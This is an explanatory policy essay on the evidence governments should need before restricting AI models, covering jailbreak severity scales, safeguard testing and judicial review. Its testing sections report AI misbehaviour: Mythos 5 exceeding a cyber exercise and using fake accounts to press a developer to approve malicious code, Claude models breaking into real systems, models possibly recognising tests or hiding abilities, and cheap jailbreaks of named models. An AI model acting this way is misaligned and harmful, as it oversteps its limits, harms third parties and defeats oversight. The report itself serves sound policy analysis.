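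Restricting AI can harm many people because it is so widely used. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) reports that more than a billion people use conversational AI every week, and it lists earlier detection of breast cancer among the useful applications of AI. Restricting a single model does far less harm than this suggests, since most users can switch to another. When Fable 5 went offline, Anthropic's older models stayed available. But criminals can switch too, so if the substitutes are good enough for ordinary users, a ban may well be useless against criminals. A ban is effective and does little harm to ordinary users only when the model has a dangerous ability that other models lack and that those users hardly need.

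Officials make mistakes about AI partly because few of them can test it. According to the United Nations panel, most countries, including many rich ones, lack the experts to evaluate the most advanced models. Officials can also favour some companies over others, which is why critics of the June order asked about the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic.

However, requiring evidence first guards only against restricting harmless models, not against leaving dangerous ones alone. Because officials would have to justify a restriction in writing but not a decision to do nothing, those who want to avoid trouble could learn not to act. One remedy is to require brief written reasons whenever an agency decides not to act on a credible warning about a model, such as the one Amazon gave the US government.

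The salmon dispute supports the third premise. Because the 1995 draft existed on paper, Canada could show that Australia had reversed its own recommendation. But governments can also write documents that reveal very little. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) analysed reports by 18 of the committees that US states have set up to study AI. Across economic sectors, the reports emphasised benefits more than risks, and their discussion of risks was often cursory and vague. These committees were biased in favour of AI and were not defending restrictions, so a ministry that wanted to justify a ban would probably write something quite different, but it could be just as shallow. A written assessment exposes errors only if the law specifies what it must contain and somebody competent is entitled to challenge it.

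### The case against

Opponents of an evidence duty reply that evidence often arrives after the harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its effects takes time to collect and assess. Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, and those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. The United Nations panel describes the same dilemma. When it presented its findings in July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026).

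The safety report is an example of the problem. It covers evidence published before December 2025, and Anthropic introduced Mythos in April 2026, so an official who consulted the newest edition on the day of the June order would have found nothing about the model. The report's leaders, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, acknowledged the lag in October 2025 in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, and said they would publish an update between editions.

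A good safety record can also mislead. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth launch. Those successes were one reason engineers neglected warnings.

This argument is strong against anyone who counts only observed harm as evidence, but a government can use a broader definition. After his veto, Newsom asked for a study of how California should govern AI, and Bommasani became one of its lead writers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) also counts predictions, models, simulations, historical comparisons and adversarial testing as evidence. Testers can show that a model writes working attacks before any criminal has tried it. How late the evidence arrives also depends on the harm. Anthropic needed only weeks to check whether other models could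 do what Fable 5 had done for Amazon's researchers. Nobody can test that quickly for a harm that appears only after millions of people have relied on a model for years.

Another objection is that companies hold most of the evidence. Bengio and colleagues note that developers have incentives to keep important information to themselves. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a web-browsing assistant that sometimes became hostile and threatened users. According to Casper and colleagues, Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on the decisions that had led to them. Some evidence may never be written down. Casper and colleagues also quote legal advice that warns companies about engineers who describe a design fault in an email, because an opposing lawyer may later use it in court. Requiring states to have evidence before they restrict a model could therefore reward developers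 for knowing as little as possible about their own models.

That is a good reason to make developers test their models and hand over the results, but a weaker reason to let governments act without evidence. Outsiders can also learn a lot about a model once it is on the market. Amazon found the jailbreak that led to the June order, and CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models itself. But before release, a government has little evidence except what the developer provides, and the developer chooses which tests to run.

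The most political objection is that industries have used demands for proof to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues describe a "deny and delay" strategy in which companies funded biased research, publicised doubts, and then said there was not enough evidence to act on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped run its campaign, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

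Casper and his co-authors suspect that some calls for evidence-based AI policy serve the same purpose. They write that five of *A Path*'s seventeen authors had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not disclose. A note added to the article later said that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but it did not name them. Transformer, an AI policy publication, observed in 2024 that many of the people calling for evidence opposed SB 1047 and doubted that AI could ever be catastrophic.

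Readers should know about these interests, but an interested party can still be right. The tobacco comparison is also a weaker argument against requiring evidence than it seems. In 1965 a cancer doctor urged Congress not to act on smoking without reasonably positive evidence, a year after the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. The industry was denying evidence that already existed, and a competent tribunal that examined that evidence would have hurt the tobacco companies. Governments have also abused science by inventing health risks to protect their farmers, which is why the SPS Agreement exists.

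The tobacco history is a better argument against versions of the duty that demand proof or consensus instead of reasonable support, or that let a company reopen the question every time it funds a new study.

### Evidence in public comments on AI rules

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (November 2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues examined who brings evidence to US regulators. Federal agencies generally have to invite public comments on a proposed rule and consider them before making it final. The researchers studied comments in 40 proceedings about AI at 10 agencies, including proposed rules and requests for information. They removed short comments, duplicates and mass campaigns, which reduced the total from 13,698 to 2,664. Then they used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited.

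Businesses cited about four sources in a comment of typical length. In comments of the same length, trade associations and coalitions cited 1.7 times as many, government bodies 2.2 times, civil society groups 2.3 times and universities 2.4 times. Individuals cited 38 percent fewer than businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites.

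About 42 percent of the research citations were to preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review. The researchers found no reliable difference between the groups in their share of preprints. An AI law that accepted only peer-reviewed studies would therefore exclude much of the research that all sides use, and probably the newest part.

More than half of the 779 commenters examined for self-citation had cited their own organisation's work at least once. But 38 of them accounted for 55 percent of all self-citations, and those 38 included 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses and 9 universities. This suggests that heavy self-citation depends more on the particular organisation than on whether it belongs to industry.

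Tran and colleagues argue that the low citation figures for businesses conflict with industry's calls for evidence-based policy, which they think may be a delaying tactic. Their data cannot establish this. The businesses that commented were not necessarily the ones that had called for evidence, and the number of citations does not measure their quality. The researchers also left out reports attached to the comments, where a company might put its test results. They acknowledge not knowing how commenters used their sources or whether those sources influenced any regulator. Still, agencies that wait for businesses to volunteer published evidence will get less of it per page than they would from any other kind of organisation in the study.

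### Agreement on disclosure

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive regulation. But they argue that knowing little about a risk is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner, because it produces the missing evidence.

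They list 15 goals of this kind. Governments could require developers to register their most advanced models, assess the risks, let independent experts assess them too, monitor how people use the models, and report serious incidents. Governments could also protect whistleblowers.

The researchers they criticise want much the same things. *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* lists more transparency and better monitoring of harms after release among its five priorities. Bommasani and colleagues recommend published safety information, outside evaluations, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harmful events, an approach they call "trust but verify". Neither side thinks a duty to disclose needs as much evidence as a ban.

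They differ more over whether people will make the demand for evidence honestly. Casper and his co-authors complain that the milestones in *A Path* are too vague to tell when researchers have reached them. One calls for a taxonomy of risks, for example, though a large one already existed. If nobody can tell when there is enough evidence, those who want to delay restrictions can always ask for more.

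Some critics of disclosure say that it burdens developers. Casper and colleagues reply that the leading companies have already promised to do the most demanding parts, which is convincing for OpenAI or Google but less so for a small developer without a compliance department. Other critics fear that disclosure will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, and that people in a democracy should not be shielded from information about what they consume. A more practical danger is that a detailed account of a model's weaknesses could help attackers, so the article proposes giving regulators the full documents and publishing a redacted version.

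Disclosure would also make it fairer to require evidence from governments before they restrict a model. A regulator that already has the developer's test results can write a risk assessment quickly and has less excuse for acting without one.

### The expected-loss calculation

A simple rule explains why a ban needs more evidence than a disclosure duty. A government should restrict a model if

probability of harm × loss × share of the loss prevented > cost of restricting

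The probability here refers only to harm the model would add. The downside of a restriction includes everything users would lose, such as the help the model would have given hospital security teams.

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that criminals will use a new model over the next year for an attack that causes $10 billion of damage. The expected loss is $200 million. A ban would prevent half of that loss, or $100 million, because some of the criminals would succeed with other tools. If the ban costs users $300 million, it is not worth imposing unless the probability of an attack exceeds 6 percent.

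A duty to report security incidents might prevent only 1 percent of the $200 million expected loss, or $2 million. If the duty costs $1 million, it is worth having even though the evidence of danger is the same.

The calculation so far assumes that the government must decide once, on what it knows today. Suppose a one-month test could show whether the model is dangerous. The model has a one-in-five chance of being dangerous, in which case the probability of an attack during the year is 10 percent. Otherwise it adds no risk, so the average probability is still 2 percent. A one-year ban on a dangerous model prevents an expected $500 million of damage at a cost of $300 million, a net gain of $200 million, while a ban on a harmless one wastes $300 million.

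If the risk and the costs are spread evenly over the year, the government's options compare as follows with never restricting the model:

| Policy | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Ban it for the whole year without a test | −$200 million | −$200 million |
| Allow it during the test, then ban it if dangerous | +$37 million | $0 |
| Withhold it during the test, then ban it if dangerous | +$20 million | +$20 million |

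The government should leave the hosted model online during the test, because suspending it for that month would cost users $25 million and prevent only about $8 million of expected damage. The best choice for the open-weight model is to withhold it for the month, because allowing its release during the test is worth nothing and a ban after publication would come too late to recall the copies. Both models are equally likely to be dangerous and would do the same damage, so the decisions differ only because an open-weight release can't be reversed.

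Delaying the open-weight model's release is worthwhile only if the government uses the time to test it. If the government withheld the model for a month, tested nothing and then let the developer publish it, the expected loss would be about $17 million. The benefit also depends on how well the test detects dangerous models. If it missed half of them, the value of withholding the model would fall from $20 million to less than $2 million.

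### When nobody can defend a probability

The rule is most useful for harms such as fraud and ordinary hacking, where investigators have past cases to learn from. It gives little guidance about unprecedented catastrophes.

Suppose the feared attack would cause $10 trillion of damage, and a ban would again prevent half of the expected loss at a cost of $300 million. The ban is then worthwhile if the probability of the attack exceeds 6 in 100,000. If one expert estimates the probability at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in a million, the ban is worth $5 billion before costs by the first estimate and $5 million by the second. Under the rule, the government should impose the ban if it trusts the first expert but not if it trusts the second, and the rule provides no way to determine which expert is right. Averaging the two estimates gives about 1 in 2,000, almost all of which comes from the first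 expert, so a government that averaged estimates would in effect let the most worried expert decide.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton researchers whom Casper and colleagues quote, say that estimates of the probability of catastrophe from AI as capable as people are not meaningful, because there are no past data to calibrate them. They conclude that governments should not act on such estimates. But the lack of data would undermine an estimate of 1 in a million as much as one of 1 in 1,000, so it does not show that the risk is small enough to ignore.

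Measures that cost less can be justified with weaker evidence of risk. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The tests did not establish that the models would do so. But an extra filter costs much less than withholding a model, so even a very small probability of such harm can justify adding one.

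When a measure is expensive and the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. A government that must show that the expected harm exceeds the cost of a ban will lose whenever the harm is unprecedented. The strong version of the precautionary principle instead requires developers to show that the expected harm does not exceed that cost. They will lose just as often, and few capable models will reach the market.

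Dividing the burden would be fairer. The government would first have to describe a specific way the model could cause the harm and produce some evidence that the model can help with the main steps. The developer, which knows the model best, would then have to respond with its own test results. If it refused to share them, the tribunal could assume they were unfavourable. A rule like this might have helped the EU with MGA, the hormone for which the United States and Canada kept their assessments confidential.

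Dividing the burden of proof does not help when nobody knows how to run the test, because the developer then has no results to share. Neither side can offer more evidence, so the decision depends on which mistake the public would rather risk. Legislators are better placed to judge that than a tribunal or an agency.

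## What tests of AI models can establish

How often a government has to decide without good evidence depends on what testers can measure. A risk assessment for an AI model has to answer four questions, and each needs a different kind of test:

1. What can the model do?
2. How much does it add to what a real user could already do?
3. How much of that do the safeguards prevent?
4. How likely is harm in the world, and how bad would it be?

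The tests are strongest for the first question and weakest for the last, which is the one that matters most for a ban.

### What a model can do

To measure ability, testers set a model a task, such as breaking into a simulated network, and count how often it succeeds. They often switch off the safeguards to learn what an attacker could get from the model if the safeguards failed. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an overview by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, covers tests for help with weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyber threats and some kinds of autonomous behaviour.

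Testers can repeat these tests cheaply and run them on several models. A success proves that the model has the ability, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because it might have succeeded with better instructions or tools.

In August 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of one such test on Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Its cyber safeguards were off, and AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which was then its standard practice but no longer is. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the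 model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

This is strong evidence that Mythos 5 can behave this way without safeguards, and that the result was not a one-off. It is weaker evidence of how often the model does so. With 43 runs, the underlying rate in that test could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 35 percent, and the rate in ordinary use could be very different. But the test gives assessors a recorded sequence of steps from an ordinary instruction to an effect on a real person, which they usually lack for harms in which a model acts on its own. The public argument over the June order had been about people misusing the models, not about harms of this kind.

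### What a model adds for a real user

A model can do well in tests and still be of little use to someone who doesn't know what to ask it or can't tell when it is wrong. The best way to find out whether a model helps such people is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the model.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Of these, 76 could use the internet but no AI models. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.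 The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). This difference could easily be due to chance.

However, the group with models had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. In growing cells, 69 percent of that group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6 times.

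So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculate that it had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the central tasks. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12 percent would finish without models and 27 percent with them, and they were wrong about both groups. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not transform what novices could do in a laboratory, but poor evidence that the models gave no help.

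The trial also tested models that have since been replaced. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out on day 28 of the 39-day trial and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so participants had little time with either. The paper appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session, and Anthropic introduced Mythos two months later.

A null result goes out of date faster than a positive one. A model that helped novices in 2025 can presumably still help them today, but if it failed to help, the reason may have been a fault that the next model does not have. In this trial, models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials for one task, and Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology models have since made far fewer errors of this kind. People also get better at using models. The researchers warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. A government could not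 reasonably cite the result in December 2026 to show that current models are either harmless or dangerous.

### Choosing what to compare a model with

A model's marginal risk depends on what testers compare the model with. Suppose untrained people complete a certain cyberattack in 5 of 100 attempts with the tools of 2021, in 20 with the best models already on the market, and in 22 with a new model. The new model adds 17 successful attacks per 100 attempts compared with the 2021 tools and 2 compared with the models already on the market.

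Companies compare their models with different baselines, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's policy compares a model with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind's compares it with a world without generative AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls the choice of baseline an open question.

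The argument for a fixed baseline is that small increases in risk add up. If each of ten successive models made an attack 10 percent more likely to succeed than the model before it, each might look acceptable beside its predecessor. With the tenth, the attack would be 2.6 times as likely to succeed as it was before the first.

But banning one model cannot remove more risk than that model adds to the risk from whatever remains available. In the example, a ban would prevent at most two successful attacks per hundred attempts, even if the model looks much more dangerous when compared with 2021. A government should therefore compare a model with its current rivals when deciding whether to restrict that model alone, and use a fixed baseline when writing rules for all developers. It could also restrict the rivals together if they run only on their developers' servers, but not if they are open-weight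 models that people have already downloaded.

To measure marginal risk, testers give the same tasks to the new model and its rivals under the same conditions, as Anthropic did after the June order. This works well for comparing what the models produce, but it doesn't include users. The biology trial did, but it compared people who had several models with people who had none, so it measured the models' combined effect. To isolate the effect of one new model, a trial would need a comparison group that used only older ones. It would need many more than 153 people to detect a small difference between the models.

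### What safeguards prevent

Testers measure safeguards by attacking them. Gray Swan, a company that tests models, publishes the chance that a single attempt will get past the safeguards. For help with chemical weapons, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives 5.7 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both from November 2026. An attacker can try more than once, which raises the chance of getting through. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 44 percent for Gemini 4 Neon and 13 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra. Real attempts are not independent, but the chance per attempt is still a poor guide to how likely a persistent attacker is to succeed.

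The non-profit FAR.AI instead measures how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In July 2026 it tested four models under identical conditions. The testers got past the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each but could not break those of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Cost is more useful for a risk assessment because it indicates who could afford the attack, and even a teenager could find $300. The results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol establish only that these testers could not break the safeguards with the methods and budget they had.

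Safeguards also have to be switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on 133 million chats with its contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. Outsiders testing the public product could not have discovered this.

### A scale for jailbreaks

Soon after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of the severity scale it had been developing with other companies. Its four criteria are capability gain (beyond existing tools), breadth (across targets and kinds of attack), ease of weaponisation and discoverability. A technique that works on only one software flaw scores zero for breadth, and one that is already public gets the full score for discoverability.

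The four scores add up to a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the level if they think it understates the danger, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, assessors stop scoring and rate the jailbreak level 0.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to find the flaw before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have scored high on capability gain. The same output would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

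The draft gives very different results for the jailbreak that led to the June order, depending on whose account of it is right:

| Criterion | Anthropic's account | The government's account |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, because weaker public models produced the same results | High, because it made a cyber weapon operable in a model with no equal on the market |
| Breadth | Not scored | Above zero, because it exposed several flaws, but officials have not said how far it reached |
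| Ease of weaponisation | Not scored | High, if the weapon really was operable |
| Discoverability | Not scored | Zero under the draft, because Amazon reported the technique privately |
| Result | Level 0 | Well above 0, with the exact level depending mainly on breadth |

Nearly all of the disagreement is therefore about capability gain. A fairly simple test could settle most of it. Testers would use the same technique to ask Fable 5 for help with attacks that weaker models cannot carry out. If Fable 5 still refused, Anthropic's claim of zero gain would hold. If it complied, the comparison with weaker models would be irrelevant. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, and the government has not published a test that shows otherwise.

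The discoverability rule looks like a mistake. A technique scores zero if it takes months of specialist work to find, but it can also score zero because a trusted person found it and kept it secret. Amazon's researchers found their technique in no more than two days. Keeping it secret stopped it from spreading but did not make it harder for others to find.

The scale also does not set a threshold for government action. It ranks jailbreaks by severity, but officials would still have to decide how severe a jailbreak must be before they act.

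*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system for jailbreaks in November 2026. The system covers capability gains, scope and how easy the jailbreaks are to deploy, and Ferreira compares it to CVSS, the standard scale for rating software flaws. There is no public sign that any government has adopted the Forum's proposal or Anthropic's draft. An agreed scale would help because developers now largely grade the faults in their own products. Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that in his experience developers listen to outside testers but dispute how severe the findings are and set their own timetables for fixing them.

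### From test results to harm in the world

No test measures how likely a model is to cause serious harm, so assessors must estimate that likelihood from test results, records of past incidents and a judgement about who would attack and why.

Even the companies' own records of incidents are incomplete. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real companies' or organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. If a developer with all its own logs can overlook a break-in for seven months, the absence of known incidents is weak evidence of safety. For open-weight models there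 may be no logs at all, because people can run them on their own machines.

Anthropic tries to combine this evidence in a regular report. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August and covering models up to 15 July, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The report bases this rating on several claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that Anthropic would probably stop much of the harm from any misalignment.

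METR reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

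If the risk is low because the models are not yet capable enough, the finding cannot be relied on once a more capable model is developed. If the methods might miss a high risk, a low result is weak evidence that the risk is low.

The review would not justify a ban either. Nobody can rule out misalignment, but the WTO's Appellate Body refused to count this kind of theoretical uncertainty as a risk. The specific weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring would be better evidence, and a government could use them to demand improvements before the next release.

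### Awareness, access and speed

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. After the AISI incident, newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in follow-up tests. XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognised the tests. If the models did recognise them, their good behaviour is weak evidence of what they would do in ordinary use.

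A model that believes nothing is real may also do things it would otherwise refuse to do. In the four break-ins, Claude's instructions described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected it to real systems. This problem mostly affects tests of how a model chooses to behave. It affects tests of ability less, because one success proves an ability, although a model could hide an ability by failing on purpose.

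Outsiders often cannot see the evidence they would need to check a developer's conclusions. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its report, and the company could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. METR had much more access for a later study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers cannot fully check them.

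Governments also withhold evidence. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced a framework for evaluating the abilities of the most advanced models in August 2026 but did not release it. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the framework is sound or whether officials apply it evenly.

Full assessments also take longer than the interval between models. In May 2026, after Anthropic had introduced Mythos in April, METR (2026) published its finding on the company's February report about Claude Opus 4.6. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of the model automating research was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed the same kind of risk from the July models and came out on 5 November, sixteen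 weeks after the date Anthropic's report covered. It agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's threshold for an early warning.

A government that suspends a hosted model for 21 days can realistically expect new tests of the model's abilities and safeguards and a comparison with rival models, but not a new trial with human users. The biology trial needed eight weeks in the laboratory, which would take up nearly all of a 60-day delay to an open-weight release before anyone had analysed the results. Agencies would do better to run such trials regularly on the best available models, and to state in each assessment which results come from an older model and why they should still hold for the new one.

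## How closely judges should check the science

Officials can misread the results of even a good test, and a developer whose model they restrict may ask a court to overrule them. The judges must then decide how much of the scientific work to check themselves. Lawyers call this degree of checking the standard of review.

Under total deference, a court accepts the government's scientific conclusions without examining them. Under *de novo* review, it weighs the evidence itself and can replace the government's conclusions with its own. Most legal systems use a standard between these two.

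In the ransomware example, the agency estimates that a new model without safeguards would lead to six extra attacks on hospitals a year. A fully deferential judge accepts that figure because it is the agency's. A judge who starts afresh might hear the experts, decide that the true figure is three, and strike down the restriction. A judge who takes a middle approach asks where the agency's figure came from, whether competent people produced it by accepted methods, and whether it justifies the restriction.

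Requiring states to produce scientific evidence would be almost worthless if judges deferred to them completely. But judges who decide the science afresh usually know less about the subject than either side's experts.

### The WTO's middle course

In *EC – Hormones*, the dispute over beef from hormone-treated cattle, the EU argued that WTO panels should accept any reasonable scientific judgement by a government, following the lenient standard in a separate agreement on anti-dumping duties. The Appellate Body refused because governments had written that standard only for anti-dumping cases. It applied the general rule that a panel must make an "objective assessment of the facts". Under this rule, a panel can neither defer completely to the government nor redo its work, which the Appellate Body thought panels were poorly suited to do.

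The ruling left a wide space between the extremes. Ten years later, in *Continued Suspension*, the EU complained that a panel had "arbitrarily chose[n] between different scientific opinions" instead of asking whether the EU had followed a plausible one. The United States replied that weighing evidence was the panel's job. The WTO Appellate Body agreed with the EU on this point and told panels to take four steps:

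1. Identify the scientific basis for the measure, which may be a minority view.
2. Check that it comes from a respected and qualified source, and that the relevant scientific community would regard it as legitimate science even if most of its members disagree.
3. Check that the government's reasoning is objective and coherent, so that the evidence sufficiently supports its conclusions.
4. Check that those conclusions sufficiently warrant the measure.

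A panel may consult experts on these points, but not on whether they would have reached the same conclusion as the government.

IELP Blog's *Administrative Law Tools and the Mood of the Appellate Body* (2008) compares this approach with a 1951 US Supreme Court opinion in which Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that judges reviewing an agency's findings should respect a "mood" rather than rigid rules. The comparison is apt, and it suggests why such cases are hard to predict, since two panels could follow the same four steps in different moods and disagree about whether the reasoning was coherent.

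*Australia – Apples* (2010) applied the steps. Australia admitted New Zealand apples only under strict conditions, partly to keep out fire blight. Its assessors had divided the route into the country into stages, estimated a probability for each, and combined these into a 3.9 percent overall probability of importation. One of the panel's experts, Dr Deckers, wrote that three of the estimates were too high, and that one of them did not sufficiently meet the standards of the scientific community.

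Australia wanted the panel to review only its final conclusions, and to accept its experts' judgements if they fell within a range that scientists could consider legitimate. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *NZ Appellee Submission* (2010) urged the Appellate Body to reject both ideas. The Appellate Body did so, reasoning that nobody can review a conclusion in isolation from the intermediate steps that lead to it.

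One flaw in Australia's assessment shows how a reviewer can find a mistake without redoing the biology. For events that "would almost certainly not occur", the assessors used a range from zero to one in a million and treated every value as equally likely. The average of that range is one in two million. If 100 million apples arrived in a year (an invented figure), the model would give an expected 50 such events. A judge who knows nothing about bacteria can see that an event expected 50 times a year does not fit the description "would almost certainly not occur".

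Choosing a better method is harder. One expert preferred a distribution that made some values more likely than others, while another thought the flat distribution was useful when uncertainty was high. The panel agreed with the first expert.

The Appellate Body upheld the finding that Australia's risk assessment was inadequate, and stressed that the panel had not decided whether Australia's estimates were right. But it said a panel must reach its own view on whether a milder measure would give enough protection, and it called this panel's repeated caution about conducting a fresh review "misplaced", in a passage that IELP Blog's *Australia* (2010) reproduces. A government therefore gets more latitude for its account of the risk than for its claim that no milder measure would work.

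Australia changed its rules in 2011, ending what was in effect a ninety-year ban on New Zealand apples (Lewis 2011, *Australians Get Their First Taste of New Zealand Apples in Ninety Years*).

### Can judges check reasoning without judging science?

Catherine Button argued in *Power to Protect* (2004) that reviewing the details of a scientific method is much the same as reviewing the substance. The apples dispute partly supports her view, because the panel had to prefer one statistician's advice to another's to find the flat distribution unjustified.

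American judges had the same argument in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), when a federal appeals court narrowly upheld limits on lead in petrol. Judge David Bazelon feared review by "technically illiterate judges" and wanted courts to focus on whether the agency had followed a fair and open procedure. Judge Harold Leventhal thought judges had to learn enough of the science to tell whether the agency had reasoned properly.

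Peel (2004), in *Risk Regulation Under the WTO SPS Agreement*, found that US and EU courts both broadly deferred to regulators on uncertain science, despite very different rhetoric, while WTO adjudicators kept giving scientists the decisive role. She argues that national and EU judges have shared legal values to guide them when the evidence is inconclusive. WTO adjudicators have no agreed way to balance trade against health, so they rely on science, which cannot settle how much risk is acceptable.

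She was writing before *Continued Suspension*, which moved the WTO closer to the courts she admired. *Of Apples and Oranges and Hormones in Beef* argues that even the later rulings lack a clear rationale, and that the closeness of review should depend on the kind of risk. *Whither Science in WTO Dispute Settlement* goes further by treating science as contested knowledge and risk regulation as political decision-making, and accepts that legal outcomes will be less certain as a result.

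Sulyok (2023) sees more promise in the trade cases. In *Lukasz Gruszczynski, Joanne Scott, The WTO Agreement on Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, a review of a legal commentary, she calls them among the most science-intensive in international law and says she thinks they hold lessons for other judges who have to use complex technical evidence.

The distinction between reasoning and science seems good enough for catching the worst mistakes. A judge can notice that an assessment skips a step, contradicts itself or concerns a different product, as the cancer studies did in *EC – Hormones*. The distinction fails when both sides' experts are competent and the outcome depends on how much weight a particular study deserves. In those cases, a judge who claims to be checking only coherence may be choosing between scientists, and should usually let the government's choice stand.

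Peel's explanation is also mildly encouraging for national AI laws. A legislature can state which way officials should err when the evidence is unclear, which gives judges the guidance that WTO panels lack.

### What strict review did in the United States

American regulators have had to support their rules with evidence for decades, and people who fear a similar requirement for AI are usually thinking of two court cases that regulators lost.

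The first concerned benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Most of its evidence came from workers exposed to far more than 10. OSHA reasoned that no level of a carcinogen was known to be safe, so it should set the limit as low as industry could manage.

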